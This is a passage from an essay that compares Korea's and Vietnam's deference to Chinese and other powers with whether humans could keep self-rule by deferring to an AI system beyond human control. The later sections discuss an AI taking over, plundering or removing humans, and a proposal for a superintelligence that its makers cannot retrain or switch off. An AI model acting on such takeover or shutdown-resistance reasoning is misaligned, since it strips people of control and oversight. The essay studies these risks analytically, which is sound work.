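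The first Manchu invasion, in 1627, had practical causes. The Ming had cut off trade, and the Manchus were so short of food that they recorded cannibalism. A Ming general was also using a Korean island as a base and encouraging Chinese farmers to flee Manchu territory. *From Frontier to Borderland*, a history of the Manchu-Korean border region, describes fairly mild terms. Joseon accepted the Manchu ruler, Hong Taiji, as an elder brother, sent him gifts and opened markets, but could keep its relationship with the Ming.

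The arrangement lasted nine years. Korean merchants avoided the markets for fear of bullying, and Hong Taiji thought the gifts poor. He used minor offences, such as Koreans crossing the Yalu to dig ginseng, to justify new demands. In 1636 he proclaimed himself emperor and expected Joseon to recognize him. Recognition would have helped him in his war with the Ming, but King Injo's court refused even to receive his envoys properly.

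Hong Taiji invaded that December and besieged King Injo in a mountain fortress. In a letter, he asked why Koreans had submitted to the Liao, Jin and Yuan but would not submit to him. Injo surrendered within two months. The terms were severe, but most eased over time.

| Term imposed in 1637 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Joseon breaks with the Ming and uses the Qing calendar | Stayed in force for official documents |
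| The king's sons and sons of high officials become hostages | The princes went home by 1645, after the Qing had taken Beijing |
| Joseon supplies soldiers, ships and weapons for Qing wars | Small units fought the Russians in the 1650s, and the demands then stopped |
| Annual tribute of 100 taels of gold, 1,000 taels of silver, 14,000 bolts of cloth, 10,000 bags of rice and other goods | The Qing reduced it in stages |
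| Joseon builds no new fortifications | Joseon built a large fortress outside Seoul in 1711 without punishment |

The first years were still very hard. The Qing demanded grain for their troops even when Korea's harvests failed. In 1638 alone, Joseon presented special gifts twelve times, in addition to its regular obligations.

The Qing could be more generous once they had conquered China, because they no longer needed Korean rice or soldiers. They also had a lasting reason to keep a Korean king in place. Yuanchong Wang argues in *Remaking the Chinese Empire* (2018) that the Manchus used Joseon's deference to establish themselves as the civilized centre of the world. Many of their subjects considered them barbarian, and tribute from a Confucian kingdom was valuable evidence against that view.

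Goryeo accepted the Jin as its superior in 1126, while the Song were still fighting them, and escaped invasion. Joseon, sincerely loyal to the Ming, refused to make the same switch to the Manchus and was invaded twice. Submitting earlier would also have been risky, since the Ming might have punished Korea while they were still strong enough. But by 1636 the Ming could do nothing to protect Korea, and the Korean court's belief in the hierarchy, which Kang credits with keeping the peace, helped to bring on a war.

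### The end of Liuqiu

In the nineteenth century, the Qing's tributaries faced a new kind of power in Western navies. Qing emperors had often refused to take part in their tributaries' quarrels, on the principle that they treated all tributaries equally. Dong-uk Lee thinks the emperors decided each case according to their own strength and circumstances, then picked a principle to justify the decision.

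After losing the Opium War, the Qing became more willing to help, at least with diplomacy. Between 1845 and 1847 they negotiated with Britain and France three times on behalf of Joseon or Liuqiu, citing their new treaties. The agreements with Britain allowed its merchants to trade only at five Chinese ports, so the Qing argued that British ships had no right to be in Korea. This protection required very little of the Qing, and it worked because Britain did not yet want much from Korea.

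Liuqiu faced a more determined power in Japan. Since 1609 its kings had deferred to both the Chinese emperor and the Japanese shogun, sending missions to each. The Meiji government, which took power in Japan in 1868, wanted clear borders and would not share authority over the islands. In 1875 it ordered Liuqiu to stop sending tribute to China. In 1879 it abolished the kingdom, made the islands a Japanese prefecture and moved the king to Tokyo.

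Envoys from Liuqiu begged the Qing to intervene. The Qing protested and negotiated with Japan over dividing the islands, but they did not fight, so Liuqiu's tribute gave it little protection. Japan's conduct is stronger evidence against the idea that deference protects self-rule, because Liuqiu had also deferred to Japan for 270 years and Japan still annexed it.

### France and Vietnam

France took southern Vietnam between 1859 and 1867, when rebellions in China left the Qing with no forces to spare. In 1874 France signed a treaty that recognized Vietnam as wholly independent, in order to remove China's claim to a say in Vietnamese affairs. Japan did the same with Korea in 1876, in a treaty that called Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan.

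Vietnam sent another mission to Beijing in 1876 and a last regular one in 1880. When French forces seized Hanoi in 1882, the Qing moved troops into northern Vietnam. China could no longer protect Vietnam from France, but the new Vietnamese emperor, Hiệp Hòa, thought Chinese recognition might protect him from his own court. Yu describes how he asked for Qing investiture in 1883, just after his ministers had deposed his predecessor. The French army blocked the land route, so the Qing allowed him to send envoys by sea, but the ministers had him poisoned before the mission could succeed.

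In June 1884 Vietnam signed a treaty that put it under French control. At the ceremony, the two sides melted down the seal that the Qing had given the founder of Vietnam's ruling dynasty. The Qing and France then went to war. A French squadron destroyed a Chinese fleet at Fuzhou in August, but Chinese troops did better on land, and a French retreat near the border in March 1885 led to the fall of the French government. The Qing still made peace that June and accepted French control of Vietnam.

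The Qing fought for Vietnam, which bordered southern China, but not for Liuqiu, which lay across the sea. The Ming had followed the same pattern in 1592 and 1609. All these countries were tributaries of high standing, so tributary duty can't explain why China defended some and abandoned others.

### How the Qing began to direct Korea

The Qing had long told foreigners that Korea was a tributary but ran its own affairs. In 1871 their foreign office said that China had never interfered in Korea's politics, religion or laws. This ambiguity gave Joseon room to govern itself under the old order, but it became dangerous once Japan and the Western powers could use Korea's independence as a reason to deal with Korea without China.

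The Qing statesman Li Hongzhang hoped that treaties would protect Korea by giving several powers an interest in it. In 1876 the Japanese diplomat Mori Arinori told him that great national decisions were made "according to comparative national strength, not according to treaties". Li called this heresy. He advised the Koreans to negotiate with Japan, and in 1882 the Qing helped arrange Korea's treaties with the United States, Britain and Germany.

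That summer, unpaid Korean soldiers mutinied in Seoul, and the Qing sent 3,000 troops. They arrested the king's father, whom they blamed for the mutiny, and kept him in China for three years. Qing soldiers occupied the capital until 1885. *Comforting fictions* lists other changes: Qing officials living in Seoul, Chinese merchants exempt from Korean courts, gunboats in Korean harbours, loans, a telegraph line, and a customs service staffed largely from China's own. Larsen sees this as modern imperialism in traditional language, and I think he is clearly right.

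Western diplomats objected less to these privileges than to China alone having them. Yuan Shikai, the Qing representative, rode in a sedan chair to the door of the royal audience hall, while other diplomats had to walk. They campaigned for years to be allowed to ride there too.

Korea was as deferential as before. It kept sending tribute and using the Qing calendar for more than a decade after 1882, and it was still under the Qing, who had left it alone for two centuries. The main change was that Japan, and perhaps Russia, might now take Korea if the Qing didn't control it. In the conquest model, the Qing now stood to lose much more by leaving Korea alone, and the value of its deference had not risen to match.

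In 1894 the Korean king asked the Qing for troops to put down a peasant rebellion. Japan sent its own army, seized the palace in Seoul and defeated China. The peace treaty of April 1895 recognized Korea's full independence and ended its tribute to China. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. Yu notes that the 1899 edition of the Qing statutes still listed Korea and Vietnam as tributaries.

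### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Did the weaker state defer to the stronger? | Result for its self-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goryeo and the Mongols, from 1259 | Yes, after long resistance | Kept its dynasty and administration, lost control of the succession |
| Joseon and Hideyoshi, 1592–1598 | No | Survived with Ming help and its own resistance, at terrible cost |
| Joseon and the Manchus, from 1637 | Yes, after two invasions | Kept its government, and the terms eased |
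| Liuqiu and Meiji Japan, 1879 | Yes, since 1609 | Lost everything |
| Vietnam and France, 1884 | Only under force | Kept an emperor with little power |
| Joseon and the Qing, 1882–1894 | Yes, without a break | Lost much of its control over trade, finance and foreign policy |

Shared norms don't explain these results well. The Mongols cared little for Confucian ethics and the Koreans considered the Manchus barbarians, yet both conquerors let a Korean king who submitted keep his throne. Japan's leaders in 1879 had grown up reading the Chinese classics, and they abolished the Ryukyu Kingdom, which had deferred to Japan for generations. The Qing knew the tributary rules well when they began to override them in Korea.

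Relative strength explains more, because it determined who had to submit and whether the old superior's help was any use. But strength alone can't explain why Joseon survived and Liuqiu did not, since the Manchus were far stronger than Joseon and Japan was far stronger than Liuqiu.

The difference seems to lie in what the stronger side wanted. Khubilai in 1260 and Hong Taiji in 1636 each faced a rival for supreme rank, and a foreign king's submission supported their claims. The Yongle emperor had similar reasons to welcome Taejong's congratulations in 1402. Korean officials could also collect goods and raise soldiers for the Mongols and Manchus. Meiji Japan and France gained little from a tributary's respect. They wanted exclusive control, and they worried that a rival would move into any country they left alone. After 1882 the Qing had the same worry about Korea.

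Kang could answer that his theory covers only states that accept a hierarchy, and that France and Meiji Japan had rejected the Chinese one. This is fair for Vietnam and Liuqiu, but not for Korea after 1882, because Korea and the Qing both still accepted the hierarchy when the Qing stopped practising restraint.

Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and the two successes have something else in common. The Mongols and the Manchus both still had much of China to conquer when Korea submitted, so they had better uses for their armies. Japan had no comparable conquest to complete when it annexed Liuqiu, and it needed only a few hundred soldiers and police.

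## Whether deference could buy humans self-rule under AI powers

Korean and Vietnamese deference worked best on superiors who wanted something a deferential king could give. An AI power, meaning an AI system or group of systems that humans could no longer force to do anything, might want quite different things. Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed case for offering such a power formal deference in exchange for self-rule. A small church and a few open letters touch on the idea, and a larger literature on power and trade bears on it indirectly.

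The church is Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski launched in 2015 while working on self-driving cars at Google. Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes its filing with the American tax authority, which gave its purpose as the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview that Futurism summarized, Levandowski said a much smarter AI would decide how it evolved, but humans could decide how to act around it. He hoped it would see them as "beloved elders" and conclude that they "should still have rights, even though I'm in charge". The church later closed, but Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) reported that he had revived it.

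Levandowski's hope resembles the tributary bargain, since humans would acknowledge the AI's higher rank and keep some rights of their own. But he relied on the AI's gratitude to uphold the bargain. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* quotes him saying that the new ruler should know "who helped it get along". Vietnam had earned similar credit as the first to congratulate the Ming, but the Yongle emperor annexed it anyway.

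The open letters rely more on argument than on rank. *Epistle to the Successor* addresses a future AI that neither loves nor hates humans. It apologizes for using up the AI's processing power and concedes that the AI can probably refute its arguments. Another plea suggests that an AI might later discover a use for humans, and that recreating them would then take more resources than having kept them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply to that plea, objects that it gives no figures and that sustaining nearly eight billion people takes a lot of resources. It adds that the argument might better support keeping a small breeding population, which would save the species without giving it much self-rule.

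### What submission would be worth

A Chinese emperor gained status from tribute, but a highly capable AI may have no use for status. In *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth distinguishes three things that people call power and uses the Yongle emperor as his example of dominance. Wentworth infers from the emperor's lavish return gifts to envoys that his dominance gave him little bargaining power, the ability to get things in trade. Instagram's founders had plenty of bargaining power after they sold their company for a billion dollars in 2012, but with only 13 employees, they commanded few people.

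Wentworth's third kind of power is getting the result you want. In 1774 an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his wealth and authority.

Wentworth thinks humans and many other animals have an instinct for dominance because a settled ranking spares them damaging fights. Kang gives a similar explanation for why agreement about rank kept the peace in East Asia. But Wentworth considers ranking a crude solution that suits agents of limited intelligence, and he expects more capable ones to coordinate in other ways, such as through markets. If he is right, an AI power would want resources and results, which human deference would not provide.

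The Yongle emperor is an awkward example for this argument. He took horses, women and eunuchs from Korea and annexed Vietnam, so his dominance brought him much more than deference. His generous gifts also suggest that he valued submission enough to reward it, which gave weaker rulers something to bargain with. Humans would lack that bargaining power with an AI that did not value submission. Such an AI would also have no reason to punish them for insolence, but it might take their land without ever demanding that they submit.

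The commenter tailcalled thinks Wentworth has this backwards, because dominance rests on credible threats and the habit of backing down is only its visible effect. Tailcalled argues that threats will matter among AIs too, since they underlie defence, law and taxes, and that a single AI will probably hold a monopoly on violence. Wentworth answers that hierarchies work badly at large scale, because everything waits for the attention of whoever is at the top. He adds that even a monopoly on violence need not create a hierarchy, since its holder could enforce property rights and contracts and otherwise leave everyone alone.

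Tailcalled is probably right that threats will persist, but that does little to make deference valuable. Submission benefits whoever makes a threat mainly by sparing them from having to carry it out. Chinese armies suffered badly in Vietnam, so a Vietnamese king's submission spared the emperor heavy losses. If an AI power could defeat humans with almost no losses or effort, their submission would spare it almost nothing.

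An AI power might still like deference for its own sake. Companies train today's language models on human writing, and a later model could learn a human taste for rank from it. Humans would be unwise to count on this, because a ruler that enjoys being obeyed may want more than ceremony.

### Why a selfish AI might spare its subjects

Economists have long asked why strong rulers don't rob everyone. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their answers to a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. His AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and for that it needs zinc, which humans own.

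Thompson concludes that humans lose everything only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future. An AI power is, by definition, one that humans cannot punish. Escape could still help if several AIs of similar strength each held a territory, because people robbed by one could take their work to another. Each AI would then have a reason to take less.

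The patient monopolist is the hardest of these cases for the idea that deference protects anyone. A single AI has no rivals, and humans cannot leave. Each year the AI can either take everything or collect a tax that leaves humans enough to make further work worthwhile. Let *T* be its yearly income from the tax, *S* its income in the first year if it takes everything, and *s* its income in each later year, when discouraged humans produce much less. The discount factor *δ* measures the AI's patience, as *d* did for the emperor in the conquest model.

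Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss of later income, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. With the invented values *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, the AI taxes if *δ* is at least two thirds. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. At *δ* = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11.

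Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a safety proposal to build AIs with short-term goals, because a powerful AI with such goals would have every reason to plunder.

In this case, Thompson writes, humans "have no choices". They pay the same tax whether they bow to the AI or curse it. Their output protects them, much as Korean grain and soldiers gave the Manchus a reason to leave a Korean king in place. But this protection is not self-rule. Thompson calls the AI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave-owner, who would pay for healthcare and education if these raised production.

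He does give one selfish reason for an AI to grant some autonomy. People invest more when they feel secure, so the AI might do better by fixing its tax rate or capping its share in advance. But the AI could break its promise once humans had built up something worth seizing, which is the commitment problem. Its interest in their future work might stop it, but only while it needed that work.

Thompson also considers an AI that has one chance to take what humans own. Humans can respond by making only enough zinc to live on until the AI pays in advance. If it is too impatient to pay, it ignores them, because stealing so little isn't worth the trouble. They would be poor but govern themselves. This outcome depends on the AI wanting the zinc humans produce, not the land they live on.

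### Whether human output would stay valuable

The monopolist case depends on human work being worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same land and energy. Thompson defends this in a footnote with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why someone who is better at every task can still gain by trading. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 units of zinc or 100 engineering designs in an hour, while a person can make one unit of zinc or a thousandth of a design. To make a unit of zinc, the AI gives up a tenth of a design, while the person gives up only a thousandth. The AI should therefore concentrate on designs and buy its zinc from people.

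The calculation includes working time but leaves out what the worker needs to survive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory can be used to work out who should do which task, but doesn't imply that anyone will earn a wage they can live on. Horses, for example, can still pull carts, but there are fewer of them than there used to be.

The theory also depends on the two sides leaving each other alone if they don't trade. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that the stronger side may gain more by killing the weaker and taking its property than by trading. Another adds that an AI would spend resources on killing humans only once and could use the freed space and energy more or less forever.

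This changes Thompson's result. Suppose the AI removes the humans, fills their land with its own machines, and earns 5 a year instead of the 1 it got from discouraged workers.

| Yearly income after taking everything | Impatient AI (*δ* = 0.5) | Patient AI (*δ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (machines can't replace humans) | Taking 11, taxing 8 | Taking 19, taxing 40 |
| 5 (machines replace humans) | Taking 15, taxing 8 | Taking 55, taxing 40 |

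In the second row, taking everything yields more than taxing at any level of patience, because 5 a year is more than the tax ever brought in. Greater patience now makes matters worse, since the gain from taking everything rises from 7 to 15. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues similarly that an AI with a longer future to gain from rebellion would accept a lower chance of success.

Patience also made the emperor more dangerous in the conquest model, because conquest raised his yearly income, whereas in Thompson's model conquest lowers the AI's income. Which model applies depends on whether the stronger side can run the country without the people already living there. Chinese emperors usually could not, although Chinese settlers made this easier in the south-west.

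Defenders of trade have a good reply to the popular analogy that humans don't trade with ants. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one of them argues that the obstacle is ants' inability to communicate with us, rather than their weakness. By this argument, humans would happily give mosquitoes stored animal blood in return for a promise never to bite, if mosquitoes could make promises. Humans and AIs can talk, so this obstacle would not prevent a deal. But the AI would still have to gain more from the deal than from using the space humans occupy.

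Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect of its work, and he suggests they could bribe it to stop. It's hard to see what they could offer an AI that had no use for anything they made.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, argues that one would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system holds so much other energy and matter, as some people hope. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose very little by letting that light through. But a man with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77, the same fraction of his wealth, just because he would never miss it, and the AI would likewise let the light through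 only if it wanted to.

Critics reply that weak parties often do well from dealing with strong ones. Workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires, and countries with tiny armies, or none, survive beside military powers. They argue that this happens mainly because fighting usually leaves the strong worse off than trading, and that generosity explains little of it. They also expect AIs to develop within existing systems of property and contract, and to avoid robbing humans because an AI that did so would set a precedent other AIs could later use against it.

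The reply is strongest if there are many AI powers and none can defeat the rest, and much weaker if one dominates or if they can agree on a rule that excludes only humans. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* identifies another weakness in the comparison with small countries. Most of a conquered nation's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time to win over or rebuild. The Ming could not profit from Vietnam while its people were in revolt, but an AI that wanted sunlight and metal would not need anyone's cooperation.

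Even if the critics are right, their argument doesn't support formal deference. In their account, humans survive whether or not they acknowledge the AIs as superior, because they hold rights under a legal system that the AIs want for themselves.

### When conquest costs nothing

In the conquest model, deference prevents conquest only if its yearly value to an AI power, *t*, is at least *y* − *g* − *c*(1 − *d*). In the table, the yield (*y* = 10) and discount factor (*d* = 0.9) are the same as before, while the costs of war (*c*) and garrisons (*g*) fall.

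| Garrison cost a year (*g*) | Cost of the war (*c*) | Deference needed to prevent conquest (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the earlier example deference was worth 1, which is enough only in the first row. In the last row, where *g* and *c* are both zero, it would have to be worth 10, the entire yield. An AI that could copy itself to do the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors might come close to that case. There would then be no war to pay for, so the discount factor drops out and patience no longer matters.

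Humans could improve their chances by asking to keep less, since a smaller *y* lowers the amount of deference they need to offer. That amount depends on the value of what they keep, not on its share of the AI's wealth. In the model's terms, Yudkowsky's point about sunlight is that an AI that gains nothing from human deference has a reason to take even a tiny yield.

The model again leaves out conscience. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a superintelligence that lets humanity survive and make its own decisions within a fixed allotment of resources. For most people, that might feel much like living in Joseon in a peaceful century. But an AI that valued human self-rule would probably respect it whether or not humans deferred to it.

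Deference could help with an AI whose good conduct was less certain, if it gave humans a way to hold the AI to its own standards, as Korean envoys did with emperors. Humans might appeal to the written principles the AI's makers had trained it on, but this would work only if the AI still cared about following them.

Deference might also be worth more if humans offered it early, while they still controlled courts, power stations and armies. Korean submission was especially useful to Mongol and Manchu rulers who still had rivals to defeat, and an AI competing with other AIs might likewise value human recognition. But humans would then have better things to bargain with than titles. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AIs legal rights, so that they have less reason to steal or rebel. An AI could use these rights even if it didn't care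 about rank, though they would lose much of their value once it no longer needed human courts to protect its interests.

### Deferring to the country that owns the AI

Governments may face a version of this choice before any AI escapes human control. One forecast of an AI race between superpowers describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies itself with the superpower it expects to win. For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a catastrophic war with its rival. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the patron later violates its sovereignty. Joseon accepted a similar risk with the Qing, but the Qing had to send soldiers to Seoul to control Joseon, and a state with superintelligence might not need to send any.

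Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan for countries such as Britain and Japan to avoid becoming "supplicants" of the United States. These countries would host data centres, keep control of supplies that AI companies need, and threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cut off their access to the best models. While they still had this leverage, they would press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them.

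Hongwu could not solve the commitment problem because his law did not bind his son. A refusal built into the AI would address that problem. But according to the plan, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy its computers, so Americans would have to hand political and military power to it permanently. The smaller states would be safer from America, but everyone would depend on an AI power.

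### Whether deference would stay formal

A Korean king could call himself the emperor's inferior and still choose his own ministers, but people who defer to AI today often give up the decision itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead users to adopt false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values.

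Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Milder cases were much more common in personal matters, with at least a moderate risk of some kind in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for the exact words of a message to a partner, sent it, and came back for the next one. A few later told the AI they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

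The researchers also tracked "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a superior, most often a mentor or expert. Some users called it "Master", asked permission for routine decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Risky conversations were more likely to show signs of actual harm when users deferred in this way. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to give up their judgment may be more likely to use such language.

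Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients to their doctors, without necessarily losing anything important. But users gave higher approval ratings to conversations that put their judgment at risk, so companies that train their models on such ratings could encourage deference. The assistant in the study could not compel anyone, and users handed it their decisions because doing so was convenient. An AI power might acquire considerable control over human affairs in the same way, without demanding it.

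Korea and Vietnam also had protections that an AI's subjects might lack. Their courts trained their own officials, and Vietnam's rulers could call themselves emperors at home partly because China seldom checked what they did there. An AI that handled people's letters, accounts and medical care would see almost everything, so people could hardly use one set of titles with the AI and another among themselves.

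In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even a kind AI would leave humans unfree. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. Free citizens can look each other in the eye, but an AI's subjects would have a strong incentive to flatter it and would plan their lives around its likely reactions. Sparrow concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should consider not building it.

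By this standard Joseon was never free either, yet Koreans gained a great deal from having their own laws and officials, and few would have preferred a Ming governor. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to avoid becoming dependent on an AI power. It is less useful to people who already depend on one, because they need to work out how much control over their own affairs they can keep.

### If humans kept the titles

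AI systems could also defer formally to humans, who would keep the highest titles while the AI systems made the decisions. This may be more likely, because companies design AI systems as assistants and the law puts humans in charge of them. Presidents could keep signing laws and directors could keep approving budgets long after they could no longer judge the advice they received.

Sharma and colleagues found that in some conversations the user required the AI to call them "Master" and follow a script of obedience, a small version of the tribute ceremony. Their classifier was meant to detect users who submitted to the AI, and it picked up these cases by mistake. The researchers suggest that such exchanges could still harm users by giving them an inflated sense of control.

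The Trịnh lords of Vietnam did something similar on a much larger scale, ruling through Lê emperors because the Lê name was still useful to them. An AI power might keep human offices for the same reason, as long as it needed the cooperation of people who would obey a human president more readily than a machine.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* makes a more reassuring comparison, to the aristocrats who lost their dominance after the Industrial Revolution but often kept their wealth. Humans might live very well on similar terms. But the aristocrats kept their property under laws that the newly powerful also relied on. An AI power might not need human property law, and titles would not give humans a way to enforce it.
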